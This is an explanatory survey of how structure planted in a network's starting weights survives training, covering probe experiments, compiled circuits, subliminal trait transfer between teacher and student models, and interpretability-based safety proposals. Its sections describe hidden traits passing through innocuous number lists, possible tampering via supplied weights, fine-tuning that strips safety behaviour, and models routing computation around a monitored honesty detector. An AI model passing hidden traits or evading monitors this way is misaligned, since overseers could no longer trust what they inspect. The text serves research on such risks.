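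Most weights had hardly moved. Two layers of that size have 262,144 weights between them, so small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output. This resembles lazy training. The researchers also used no weight decay. With 256 neurons per layer, training eventually became unstable, the loss rose sharply and the letter disappeared. The experiment shows how long a mark can last in a wide network, but the letter had no function that the network could have used or lost.

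Differences in behaviour that come from the starting weights can also survive training if the training examples never test them. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, studied graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. They attacked trained networks by making small, deliberate changes to the inputs. Performance under attack differed by up to 50% depending on the initial weights, and some choices of weights improved resistance without lowering accuracy on unaltered data. Training on unaltered examples does little to change how a network responds to altered ones, so the starting weights can still affect that response.

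Ennadir and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the damage an attack can do. This limit rises with the size of the initial weights and the length of training. A high upper limit doesn't mean the damage will be large, so the experiments are the better evidence. But they vary general properties of the starting weights and don't follow a planted concept through training.

### A planted concept in a board game

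The most direct test of whether a planted concept persists is *Attempting to influence transformer representations via initialization*, an experiment that the LessWrong user speck1447 posted on 13 January 2026. The plan was to train a small network to store a concept in a known place, copy that network into a larger one, and see whether the concept stayed in that place.

The networks played Domineering on a 16 × 16 board. One player places dominoes vertically and the other horizontally, and a player who can't move loses. speck1447 divided the board into 16 sectors of 4 × 4 squares. For each sector, the small network had to predict the number of legal vertical moves minus the number of legal horizontal ones. It learned this alongside the usual tasks of choosing a move and judging who was ahead.

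The small network became layers 0, 1 and 2 of the large one. These layers also had new attention heads and MLP neurons with random input weights and zero output weights, so the residual stream through these layers initially matched the small network's exactly. All the large network's weights, copied and new, were then trained only on playing the game, with no sector target.

speck1447 trained five types of model, each with three random seeds:

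- a small network with the sector target
- a small network without it
- a large network with random starting weights
- a large network started from the small one with the target
- a large network started from the small one without the target.

The last type is a control for the head start that a large network gets from copying any trained small one. Both kinds of copy made the large network learn faster. If the head start alone made sector counts easier to find, copying the small network trained without the sector target should have made them easier to find too.

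To look for the concept, speck1447 fitted a ridge probe, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to the activations at layer 2. The probe's score is the share of the variation in sector counts that it explains. At the end of training, the score averaged about 33% in networks started from the small network with the target and about 28% in those with random starts. Networks started from the small network without the target scored below the random ones, so the head start doesn't explain the gain. The order was the same when speck1447 compared the models at equal loss.

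Little of the planted structure survived training. Training had forced the small network to make the counts easy to read out linearly, and the large network began with the same activations at layer 2. By the end, the probe could explain only a third of the variation, and most of that third was also available in networks that had inherited nothing.

### Will the gap close?

The five-point gap was still shrinking when training ended. speck1447 fitted two kinds of curve to it:

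gap = c + A t^(−b) (a power law)

gap = c + A e^(−kt) (an exponential)

In both, c is the gap that would remain after unlimited training. The best estimate of c was about zero for the power law and clearly above zero for the exponential.

The exponential and power-law fits disagree because the two curves slow down differently. An exponential's distance from its limit, c, shrinks by the same fraction in every equal stretch of training, so the curve soon flattens out. If the data are still falling slowly at the end, the exponential fit tends to put c just below the last measurements. A power law can keep falling slowly for much longer. With b = 0.5 and c = 0, for instance, a gap of 5 points would take four times as much training to shrink to 2.5.

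Power laws predicted the rest of the run better than exponentials when speck1447 fitted both to the first 20% of training, but worse when the fits used the first 60%. The late measurements were noisy, so these results don't clearly favour the exponential. The power law's estimate of c was also very uncertain. Its 95% interval reached down to −0.2, which would mean that the planted network eventually scored 20 points worse than a random one.

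The bowl model suggests why both shapes fit. A single direction gives an exponential, but a planted concept is spread over many directions with different values of k. If these values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the average fraction left is

(1 − e^(−0.1t)) / (0.1t),

which is 20% at t = 50 and 2% at t = 500. This is close to a power law, although every part of it decays exponentially. A lasting gap would require some directions in which k is exactly zero and nothing else, such as weight decay, pulls on the weights. A probe score is not a weight, so the comparison is loose, but it explains why a curve from one stretch of training is poor evidence about the limit.

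speck1447's own guess is that the gap will settle slightly above four points, and that if it doesn't, it will vanish. Longer training would be a better test than a better curve. It would also help to use more than three seeds and stronger games, since the training data came from a weak program that looked only one move ahead.

### Readable, used or still there

Even a permanent gap would not show that the large network used the sector counts. Three questions about planted structure are easy to confuse: whether a probe can still read the information, whether the network uses it, and whether the original circuit is still in place.

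A probe shows only whether information can be read from the network. Information can remain readable as a by-product of some other computation, even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing the sector information from layer 2 and measuring whether the network plays worse. speck1447 did not run such a test and said they did not expect the network to use the sector counts in their planted form.

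The probe also can't show whether the concept stayed where it was planted. Because speck1447 fitted it to each network's activations, the probe could find the counts along any direction in layer 2. Rotating the activations would leave its score unchanged. A stricter test would fit the probe to the small network and apply it, without refitting, to the trained large one. If the probe still worked, the planted directions would have kept their meaning.

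Finding the original weights intact is also weak evidence. The letter "a" stayed in place without doing anything. In *Exact Network Surgery* (2026), a block added to a network stayed frozen for all 600 training steps because its gate and output weights both started at zero, which cut it off from training. The rest of the network kept learning, and its loss was almost the same as in two versions where the block did learn.

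Performance is just as indirect a measure of whether planted structure survives. The benefit of adding a constant to MLP weights faded with longer training, but networks without the constant may have caught up while its effect on the weights remained. Conversely, planted structure could produce a lasting gain in accuracy by guiding early training in a good direction, even if the structure itself later disappears.

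### Following a hand-written circuit

Hand-written circuits make these questions easier to separate because the researcher knows what the circuit did at the start. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used Tracr to compile a transformer that counts how often the letter "a" appears in a string, then trained it to count "b" instead.

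In some of the training data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, so the network could get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding that amount. When it trained on such data, its attention stayed on the a's. Its attention moved only when the data lacked this relation and training used the larger of two learning rates. At the smaller rate, the planted pattern remained even when it was useless for the new task.

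Where the old circuit remained useful, the result agrees with the bowl model. At the small learning rate, the pattern persisted because there was little effective training. Both learning rates were far below the usual ones for training from scratch, at a tenth and a hundredth of the rate used to pretrain the researchers' other models. In the bowl model, t is the learning rate times the number of steps, so 10,000 steps at a hundredth of the rate have the same effect as 100 steps at the full rate. Tracr's attention is also nearly all-or-nothing, which leaves training almost no slope to follow and may have further protected the pattern.

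Jain and colleagues ran a fuller set of tests on a transformer that had learned from examples how to count letters. After they trained it to count only b's, it could lose the ability to report the number of a's, but a probe could usually still read that number from its activations. When this training used a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability. They call such neurons a wrapper, a small addition that changes how the network uses an old ability without deleting it.

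They also retrained the networks on the original task to see how quickly the ability returned. When the new task had built on an ability well established in pretraining, the network recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the least favourable case, recovery took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a network that had first learned to count b's and then had to learn to count a's. Fast recovery suggests that much of the old circuit remained, although keeping some generally useful parts can also help a network relearn quickly.

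Jain and colleagues got a similar result with simple stories. They trained a language model to stop writing plot twists, using three procedures. After one of them, 12% of its stories had a twist, the same as for a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. They then trained both models to write twists. The first model had kept some of its ability to write them, which gave it an early advantage. After 30 steps, 56% of its stories had a twist, against 31% for the second model, and after 300 steps the shares were 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps, the second model had overtaken it, at 81% against 75%.

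Circuits that language models learn by themselves can also survive further training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified the attention heads that Meta's Llama-7B uses to track which object goes with which label. The same set of heads still did this accurately in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. This is evidence that the three models still use the circuit, and a probe could not have provided it.

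*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tracked a 124-million-parameter language model as its training data switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five induction heads stood out before the switch and 8,000 steps after it, and their attention remained about as selective. Both collections contain plenty of repetition, so training rewarded these heads throughout.

Neither of these studies involved a planted circuit. A circuit that a network learned already fits the surrounding layers, and it formed because it helped reduce the training loss. A hand-written circuit surrounded by random weights has neither advantage. The closest experiment to date, the compiled counter, tracked planted weights through fine-tuning but not through a full training run from a mostly random start.

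### Starting weights from a mouse's brain

Scrambling a planted pattern before training is another way to find out what matters in it. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases for recurrent neural networks*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) scrambled weights derived from a mouse's visual cortex. They used a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time and feeds its activations back into itself. Each of the network's 312 units stood for a recorded neuron.

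For each pair of neurons, the researchers drew a random positive number and multiplied it by two measures of how closely the neurons' activity had matched. The starting weights came from this shared activity, not from a map of the neurons' physical connections. The researchers also made a shuffled version by permuting these weights. The usual start was an orthogonal matrix, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1.

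During training, a penalty discouraged connections between distant neurons. The direct version also depended on how easily signals could travel between two neurons, while the matched version pushed the distribution of signal routes towards the one in the mouse. The table shows average accuracy over 20 runs.

| Penalty | Starting weights | One-step navigation | Judging noisy motion | Respond or hold back |
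|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Usual | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| Direct | Brain-derived | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| Direct | Brain-derived, shuffled | 95.0% | 86.6% | 95.1% |
| Matched | Usual | 75.8% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Matched | Brain-derived | 98.5% | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Matched | Brain-derived, shuffled | 96.3% | 84.7% | 95.1% |

Shuffling made no significant difference. Shakiba and colleagues conclude that the gain came mainly from the statistics of the weights, and that it didn't matter exactly which neurons they connected.

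Another of their tests complicates this, because replacing the nonzero weights with fresh draws from the same overall distribution clearly reduced performance. Shuffling individual weights would also preserve that distribution, so it should do similar damage. Possibly the shuffle only changed which neuron each row and column of the matrix belonged to, which would move the whole pattern of strong and weak connections to different positions in the brain but leave it intact. The researchers' descriptions leave this unclear, since they write both that the shuffle separates weights from neuron positions and that it disrupts their assignment to pairs of neurons.

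Brain-derived weights also differ from the usual orthogonal start in several ways at once. They are all positive, whereas an orthogonal matrix generally mixes positive and negative weights. When the researchers allowed only positive weights during training, every network with the usual start fell to about chance accuracy, while the brain-derived ones, shuffled or not, mostly kept their accuracy. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the sign and spread of the weights, which a designer could copy without recording any neurons.

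The starting weights affected the structure of the trained networks. Under the direct penalty, networks with the usual starting weights developed hubs (highly connected units) that tended to connect to each other. In networks with brain-derived starting weights, hubs tended to connect to less connected units, and shuffling didn't reverse this. Since the penalty was the same, the difference must come from the starting weights. But Shakiba and colleagues did not compare the final weights with the initial ones, so the pattern may have persisted from the start or training may have produced it.

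Once a network has begun to learn, the arrangement of its weights matters much more. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) found that shuffling a network's weights after brief training badly harmed its later performance, even when they preserved the signs. By then the weights had adapted to each other, and their overall distribution no longer captured what was useful about them. The same may be true of planted weights that come from a trained network. Lee and colleagues' automaton-trained weights lost nearly all their benefit when only the statistics of individual weights were kept.

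## Does a shared starting point let one model pass hidden traits to another?

Two networks that start from the same weights share arbitrary details that other networks lack, such as which direction in the residual stream encodes a given fact. These details can let information pass between the networks unnoticed. In subliminal learning, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs and picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the outputs have no visible connection to it.

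Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model to love an animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any completions that referred to the animal and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy came to prefer the same animal, although it had never received the instruction. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appears reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

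The effect was strong when Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) replicated it with Qwen2.5-7B in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They asked each model about its favourite animal and collected 2,000 answers. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of them, while a student trained on number lists from a teacher that favoured cats chose them in 91.1%. A control student trained on lists from an ordinary teacher chose cats in 2.9%, so training on numbers alone did not cause the change.

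Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models with different starting weights. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Through Noise* that a trait passed to a student with a different architecture only if the student had first learned to imitate the teacher directly. In these language model experiments, "the same starting weights" means that teacher and student start from the same pretrained model. They therefore share far more than randomly drawn starting weights, so the clearest evidence about initialization comes from small networks.

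### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this experiment with 100 random seeds. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of pure noise. It never trains on digit images, labels or the teacher's digit outputs.

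The student then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The spare outputs carry information because they are computed from the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. Training the teacher to recognize digits changes those layers, which also changes the spare outputs.

### Why a small step can't lead away from the teacher

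Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the student moves in a useful direction. For the digit network, the argument has four steps:

1. Training changes the teacher's weights by Δ. If this change is small, the teacher's spare outputs on a given noise image change by about JΔ, where J contains the slopes of those outputs with respect to the weights.
2. The student still has the original weights, so its spare outputs differ from the teacher's by this same amount, JΔ.
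3. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by s = ε JᵀJΔ, where ε is the learning rate.
4. The dot product of the student's change with the teacher's is s · Δ = ε |JΔ|².

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's weights. The step points partly towards those weights if the spare outputs changed at all, and otherwise the student stays where it is.

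Suppose a model has one spare output, whose slopes with respect to two weights are 2 and 1, and the teacher's weights change by 0.1 and −0.3. The output changes by 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = −0.1. The student's weights then change in proportion to −0.2 and −0.1. The student's first weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01, which is positive.

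This argument assumes identical starting weights, a teacher that has moved only slightly, and a single small step by the student. With different starting weights, the student would use its own slopes, and its outputs would have differed from the teacher's even before the teacher learned anything. The dot product would no longer be a square and could be negative. The student could also move towards the teacher's weights without acquiring its trait. The theorem connects the movement to the trait by assuming that the teacher took one small gradient step towards the trait.

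Real training takes many steps, but Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the proof covers only the first and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the alignment throughout training. The student's update also improved digit recognition in 78% of steps, but only slightly. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular. When they removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. The transfer came from this slight alignment adding up over many steps.

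An identical start doesn't guarantee that a trait passes, even between small networks. Zhang and Chen trained a network on images of digits and clothing, then made a teacher by training it further to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. A narrow fully connected student picked up about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, while convolutional students picked up practically none. A simulated quantum network picked up 95%. Zhang and Chen attribute the differences to how much of the hidden change is visible in the outputs the student copies.

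### Which weights have to match?

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published a set of controls for the digit experiment, using a network with one hidden layer.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same start, hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
| Same start, output weights frozen | 73.11% |
| No training | 8.37% |

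The third row matches the last because the digit outputs depend only on the hidden layer and the digit output weights, and neither changed. The fourth row shows that changes in the hidden layer account for nearly all of the transfer. Li and colleagues conclude from the second row that a shared start is strictly necessary.

Brockers and colleagues had already found an exception in May. They gave the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time. A student with new hidden layers learned less efficiently but still learned digits if it had enough spare outputs. With new weights for the digit outputs, the student's accuracy stayed at chance, and new weights for the spare outputs also severely disrupted the transfer. The student could even have a different number of hidden layers or be a convolutional network, as long as both sets of output weights matched the teacher's.

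Each spare output in effect measures the teacher's last hidden layer along a fixed random direction. A student that uses the same directions can match enough of these measurements only by developing a similar hidden layer. The student's digit output weights, which are never trained, must then map that layer to digits as the teacher's do. If Li and colleagues' second student had new output weights as well as a new hidden layer, as "different initialization" suggests, the two results agree.

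This narrows the role of the starting weights but doesn't remove it. In Brockers and colleagues' networks, the common code came from the shared output weights, which were part of the random initialization. Transfer also required these weights to stay close to their starting values. When the last hidden layer was very wide, they drifted during training and transfer collapsed, even though teacher and student had started out identical.

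### The disagreement over language models

Language models use the same output matrix for every word and number, so the parts are harder to separate. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that hidden traits pass only to a student that shares the teacher's starting point. On their account, an instruction to love owls changes a model's choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights, and only a student with the same connections can link those numbers back to owls.

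To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. The increase is good evidence that accidental features shared by teacher and student can carry traits. But the two always had the same noise, so the experiment can't show that transfer requires shared noise.

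Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the mechanism more specifically. A steering vector is a direction that, when added to the residual stream, pushes a model's behaviour towards some trait. They calculated one for the teacher:

v = average activation with the trait instruction − average activation with a neutral one.

Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added v to a model with no trait instruction, a student trained on its numbers acquired the trait.

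The same vector affects both what a model writes about animals and, in less meaningful ways, which numbers it picks. Learning the vector can help a student predict the teacher's numbers, and it also gives the student the preference for the animal. The effect on numbers is specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between models fails. In one test, adding OLMo-3's own steering vectors made that open model worse at predicting number lists that Qwen wrote under the same trait instructions.

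The account doesn't fit every result. Hadley and Gultepe found vector-like changes in students whose teachers had been steered with a vector, but not in students whose teachers had received an instruction, even though the second group acquired the preference at least as well. Blank and colleagues also report that the effect occurs only when the optimizer adapts the step size for each weight and training adjusts a small set of added weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed it in a small model trained with plain gradient descent on all the weights.

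### Transfer without a shared start

The main finding of Tang and colleagues' October 2026 paper is that traits can pass between models that don't share their initial weights. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose versions differ in known ways. Some Pythia models started from the same random weights but were trained on their text in a different order. Others started from different weights, and the OLMo models could also differ in the text itself.

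They trained each teacher to prefer an animal and each student on its teacher's filtered number lists. They trained control students on lists from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last two columns cover only those students and give their gain over the matching control in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
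|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
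| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would predict. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary for transfer, although transfer without one is usually weak. The medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out the less successful students. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. In some rows, only 14% to 19% of students beat the controls, so a small experiment could easily miss the effect, which may be why earlier attempts failed.

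A failed transfer can also be due to how the student trains. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would best explain a set of number lists. In 18 of 20 attempts with Qwen2.5-7B, they recovered an instruction that named the right animal. The method also worked on some lists whose students had not acquired the trait. Some of those students did acquire it when Hu and colleagues trained only the students' token embeddings.

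Tang and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is less surprising, because the probabilities can include the word "bear" even when the text doesn't. When the researchers limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, the transfer dropped sharply. Almost none remained when the teacher was a Pythia model with 160 million weights and the student was one with 410 million. The number lists are therefore better evidence of a hidden code shared by different models.

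That code might come from the models' training text. If many documents associate cats with the number nine, two models could learn the association independently. Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies alone can carry a preference. They made artificial lists that matched how often the teacher used each number but were otherwise unrelated to its output. Between copies of the same model, these lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The researchers don't establish whether the same frequencies explain transfer between different models.

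Pretraining also affects how well a preference passes between copies of the same model. Tang and colleagues tested this by using copies of Pythia from the same stage of pretraining as teacher and student, and repeating the test at different stages. Each pair started out identical, as the theorem requires, but transfer through number lists was weak until late in pretraining, when it rose sharply. The abilities to pass on a preference and to acquire one developed separately. A small experiment on LessWrong, *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, also suggests that transfer depends on more than a shared starting point. Among five Pythia models from different seeds, two were the best at both teaching and learning a trait, and sharing a seed gave no clear advantage.

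In the digit networks, the student and teacher train on unrelated data, so their random starting weights are the only plausible source of a common code. Language models can also acquire one from pretraining. The random starting weights still seem to contribute in Pythia, where sharing them raised the proportion of successful students from 19% to 47% when the data order differed. In OLMo, when the training text differed, the proportion was 37% whether or not the models shared starting weights. Whoever supplies the starting weights may therefore supply part of the code, which matters if that person has tampered with them. However, a trait can still pass between models with different starting weights.

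## Could initial weights be used to make AI systems safer?

If a network starts from random weights, anyone checking it for dangerous behaviour has to find its mechanisms after training. Building a structure into the initial weights could shorten that search, because the designer knows in advance what the structure does and where it is.

Alex Ray proposes using starting weights this way in *Hacking the Transformer Prior*. The "prior" is the range of networks that training tends to produce, and Ray wants to shift it towards networks that people can understand. Ray's analogy is with programming, which is easier with a good library of small, general-purpose functions. Induction circuits resemble functions of this kind, except that transformers learn them unaided. Ray would write a library of such functions in RASP, plant them in a small fraction of a language model and start the rest from ordinary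 random weights. The work would then go in a loop:

1. Study trained transformers to find out which functions they contain.
2. Write versions of these functions that people understand.
3. Train a new transformer that starts with all of them.
4. Repeat.

If the loop ever produced a network made entirely of human-written functions, Ray thinks it would probably be an "Ontologically Transparent Machine".

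speck1447, who ran the Domineering experiment, had a more modest hope: that a large model would keep a concept where a small, readable model had put it. For example, a small transformer could learn to judge whether a text is positive or negative in tone, and then become part of a larger model that predicts text. Researchers would know where in the large model to look for sentiment, and nobody would have to write a circuit by hand.

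### Why training might build on the planted part

speck1447 gives two reasons to expect this. One is that training makes circuits out of parts that already work a little. The two heads of an induction circuit, for example, are useless without each other, so both get only a weak training signal at first. If one of them works from the start, the other has something to build on.

This argument doesn't guarantee that the planted part keeps its meaning, because a network could use a sentiment circuit's output to compute something else. speck1447 responded by testing whether the planted concept at least stayed readable, and the Domineering networks did retain a small trace of it.

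The other reason is that gradient descent moves in small steps, so it tends to find solutions close to where it starts. Adjusting the layers that use a planted result should change the weights less than building a second version elsewhere. But in a wide network, small changes to many weights can add up to a new computation, so a duplicate may be close to the starting point too.

The best evidence that learning concentrates where a network already has relevant structure comes from a method that doesn't rely on initial weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on English and Spanish stories and reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. Examples labelled as Spanish could change only the reserved weights and the embeddings. After training, the researchers removed this restriction and measured the gradients on Spanish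 text. Relative to the size of the weights, the gradients were much larger in the reserved part. Apparently, once part of a network handles a subject, further learning about that subject under ordinary gradient descent occurs mostly there. Structure planted in the initial weights would have to start this process without restricting which weights the Spanish examples could change.

### Nobody can write honesty as a circuit

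An induction circuit takes four lines of RASP to write, but no one knows how to write a circuit for honesty or harmlessness. An honesty circuit would have to compare what the model is about to output with what it represents as true, on any subject and in any phrasing.

Ray's loop also depends on understanding trained circuits well enough to rewrite them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) shows how slow this can be even in models designed to be readable. The researchers spent roughly a day interpreting circuits for each of three tasks, which they had chosen because they seemed simple. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour. As an example of how explanations can fall short, they cite a series of studies of networks trained on algebraic group operations,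 in which a second team found the first team's explanation incomplete and a third team then found both explanations incomplete.

A designer might avoid this problem by copying a mechanism from a trained model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmful answers depend on a small set of weights. Removing these weights sharply reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and largely preserved other abilities, though the models also refused harmless questions about finance more often. But the researchers found these weights by searching trained models, and identifying them does not show what they compute.

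speck1447's approach needs only a small model that has learned the concept from labelled examples. This moves the difficulty to the labels. If the examples of honesty can be explained by a shortcut, such as a cautious tone, the small model may learn the shortcut and pass that on.

### The model may compute the same thing elsewhere

A large model could keep a planted honesty detector intact while other layers determined what it said. A monitor that read the detector would then give false reassurance.

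Language models often have more than one way to produce a result. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled an attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer contributed more and partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation for single attention heads in several models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes part of the effect to normalization. Removing one component's output can leave a shorter vector in the residual stream, which normalization then scales up, so the remaining components have a larger effect. Some of the compensation may therefore not involve backup circuits.

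The Hydra effect appeared in models whose training had never involved disabling a layer, so redundancy can evidently develop without any obvious reward for it. This weakens the argument that a network is unlikely to learn an operation twice if a planted version already works.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems doesn't work in the long run. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) quotes the historical pattern behind this claim. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress later stalls, and the breakthrough comes from methods that use more computation through search and learning. In computer vision, for example, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but later abandoned them for neural networks.

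Some results on planted structure fit this pattern. For example, KBANN had an early lead on a DNA task but fell slightly behind as the number of examples grew.

speck1447 had the Bitter Lesson in mind and chose initialization partly for that reason. A penalty that rewards a human-chosen concept throughout training could hold the network back, whereas training can discard a planted concept that turns out to be unhelpful. Sutton's vision example also leaves some room for built-in structure, since he notes that modern networks kept convolution and certain invariances. These are much more general than a rule about edges, and an induction head is arguably closer to them than a hand-written theory of honesty would be.

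However, this defence conflicts with the safety goal, because training that is free to discard the planted structure can do so in exactly the cases where a safety researcher needs it. In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Daniel Filan draws a different conclusion from Sutton's essay. He would prefer to encourage transparency during training, because it may be hard to design models by hand that are both transparent and capable.

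### Later training may overwrite it

Planted structure has to survive initial training and any later fine-tuning. In the Domineering experiment, most of what made the concept easy to read was gone by the end of initial training.

Fine-tuning can weaken even the safety behaviour that developers train into finished models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can make a model comply with harmful requests. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safety behaviour too.

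Early influences can still last. Models grown with MIDAS, for example, kept their repeated blocks and their reasoning advantage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data improved a model's behaviour, and that the improvement persisted through later training. But unlike planted weights, those documents kept influencing the model during pretraining.

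### Holding a concept in place during training

The obvious remedy for initial structure that fades during training is to keep enforcing it throughout training. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, introduced a way to control which weights each training example can change, and Shilov and colleagues refined it. In a larger test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, reserving a small part of every layer for biology, and then set the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of general performance, the model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without those articles, probably because articles with other labels also contain biology.

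They then tried to restore the lost knowledge by fine-tuning on biology. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects. It took only 50 steps when the knowledge had been removed from a finished model by a standard method. Their method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

Sparse Concept Anchoring puts the pressure on activations instead of weight updates. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose a direction v for a concept before training. They scale every activation vector z to length 1 and add a penalty for labelled examples of the concept:

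anchor penalty = 1 − z · v.

The penalty is 0 when z points along v and 1 when the two are perpendicular. Another term keeps the vectors for different inputs from crowding together. For each pair of vectors, it adds their dot product raised to the power of 100, which is about 0.37 for a dot product of 0.99 but only 0.00003 for 0.9. The term therefore affects only vectors that nearly coincide.

They tested this on autoencoders, small networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The inputs were colours, each given as amounts of red, green and blue, which the network had to compress into four or five numbers. About 83 of 96,064 training samples, or 0.09%, carried the label "red", and the labels were deliberately unreliable. The anchor penalty pulled these samples towards the first dimension.

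After training, Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. While the network is running, suppression subtracts the part of the activation that points towards red. Ablation permanently sets the weights for the red dimension to zero. The table shows how much each raised the reconstruction error.

| Colour | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: ablation | Isolated: suppression | Isolated: ablation |
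|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With only the anchor, ablation damaged cyan as much as red, because nothing stopped the network from using the first dimension for other colours too. The "isolated" version adds a penalty that pushes all samples away from that dimension. The penalty is strong early in training, to clear the dimension, and weakens later so that the anchor can pull red into it.

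The damage was also close to what the geometry predicts. If suppression leaves the decoder with no information, the decoder should output a middle grey. Each of the three colour values for red is then wrong by 0.5, for a mean squared error of 0.25. Ablation should instead produce a random colour, with an expected error of one third.

These figures come from the most selective of the best-performing models among 60 training runs. On a scale where 1 means the damage to each colour depended entirely on its similarity to red, suppression averaged 0.95 across runs and varied little. Ablation averaged 0.86 and varied much more, so a single run may not isolate the concept.

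Fraser and Wielopolski also address the common worry that using interpretability in training teaches models to hide what they represent. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, they argue that anchoring creates no pressure to hide a concept, because it never penalizes a network for representing red, only for representing it in the wrong place. They leave open whether a transformer could bypass an anchored concept, for instance by using attention to fetch the information from another token.

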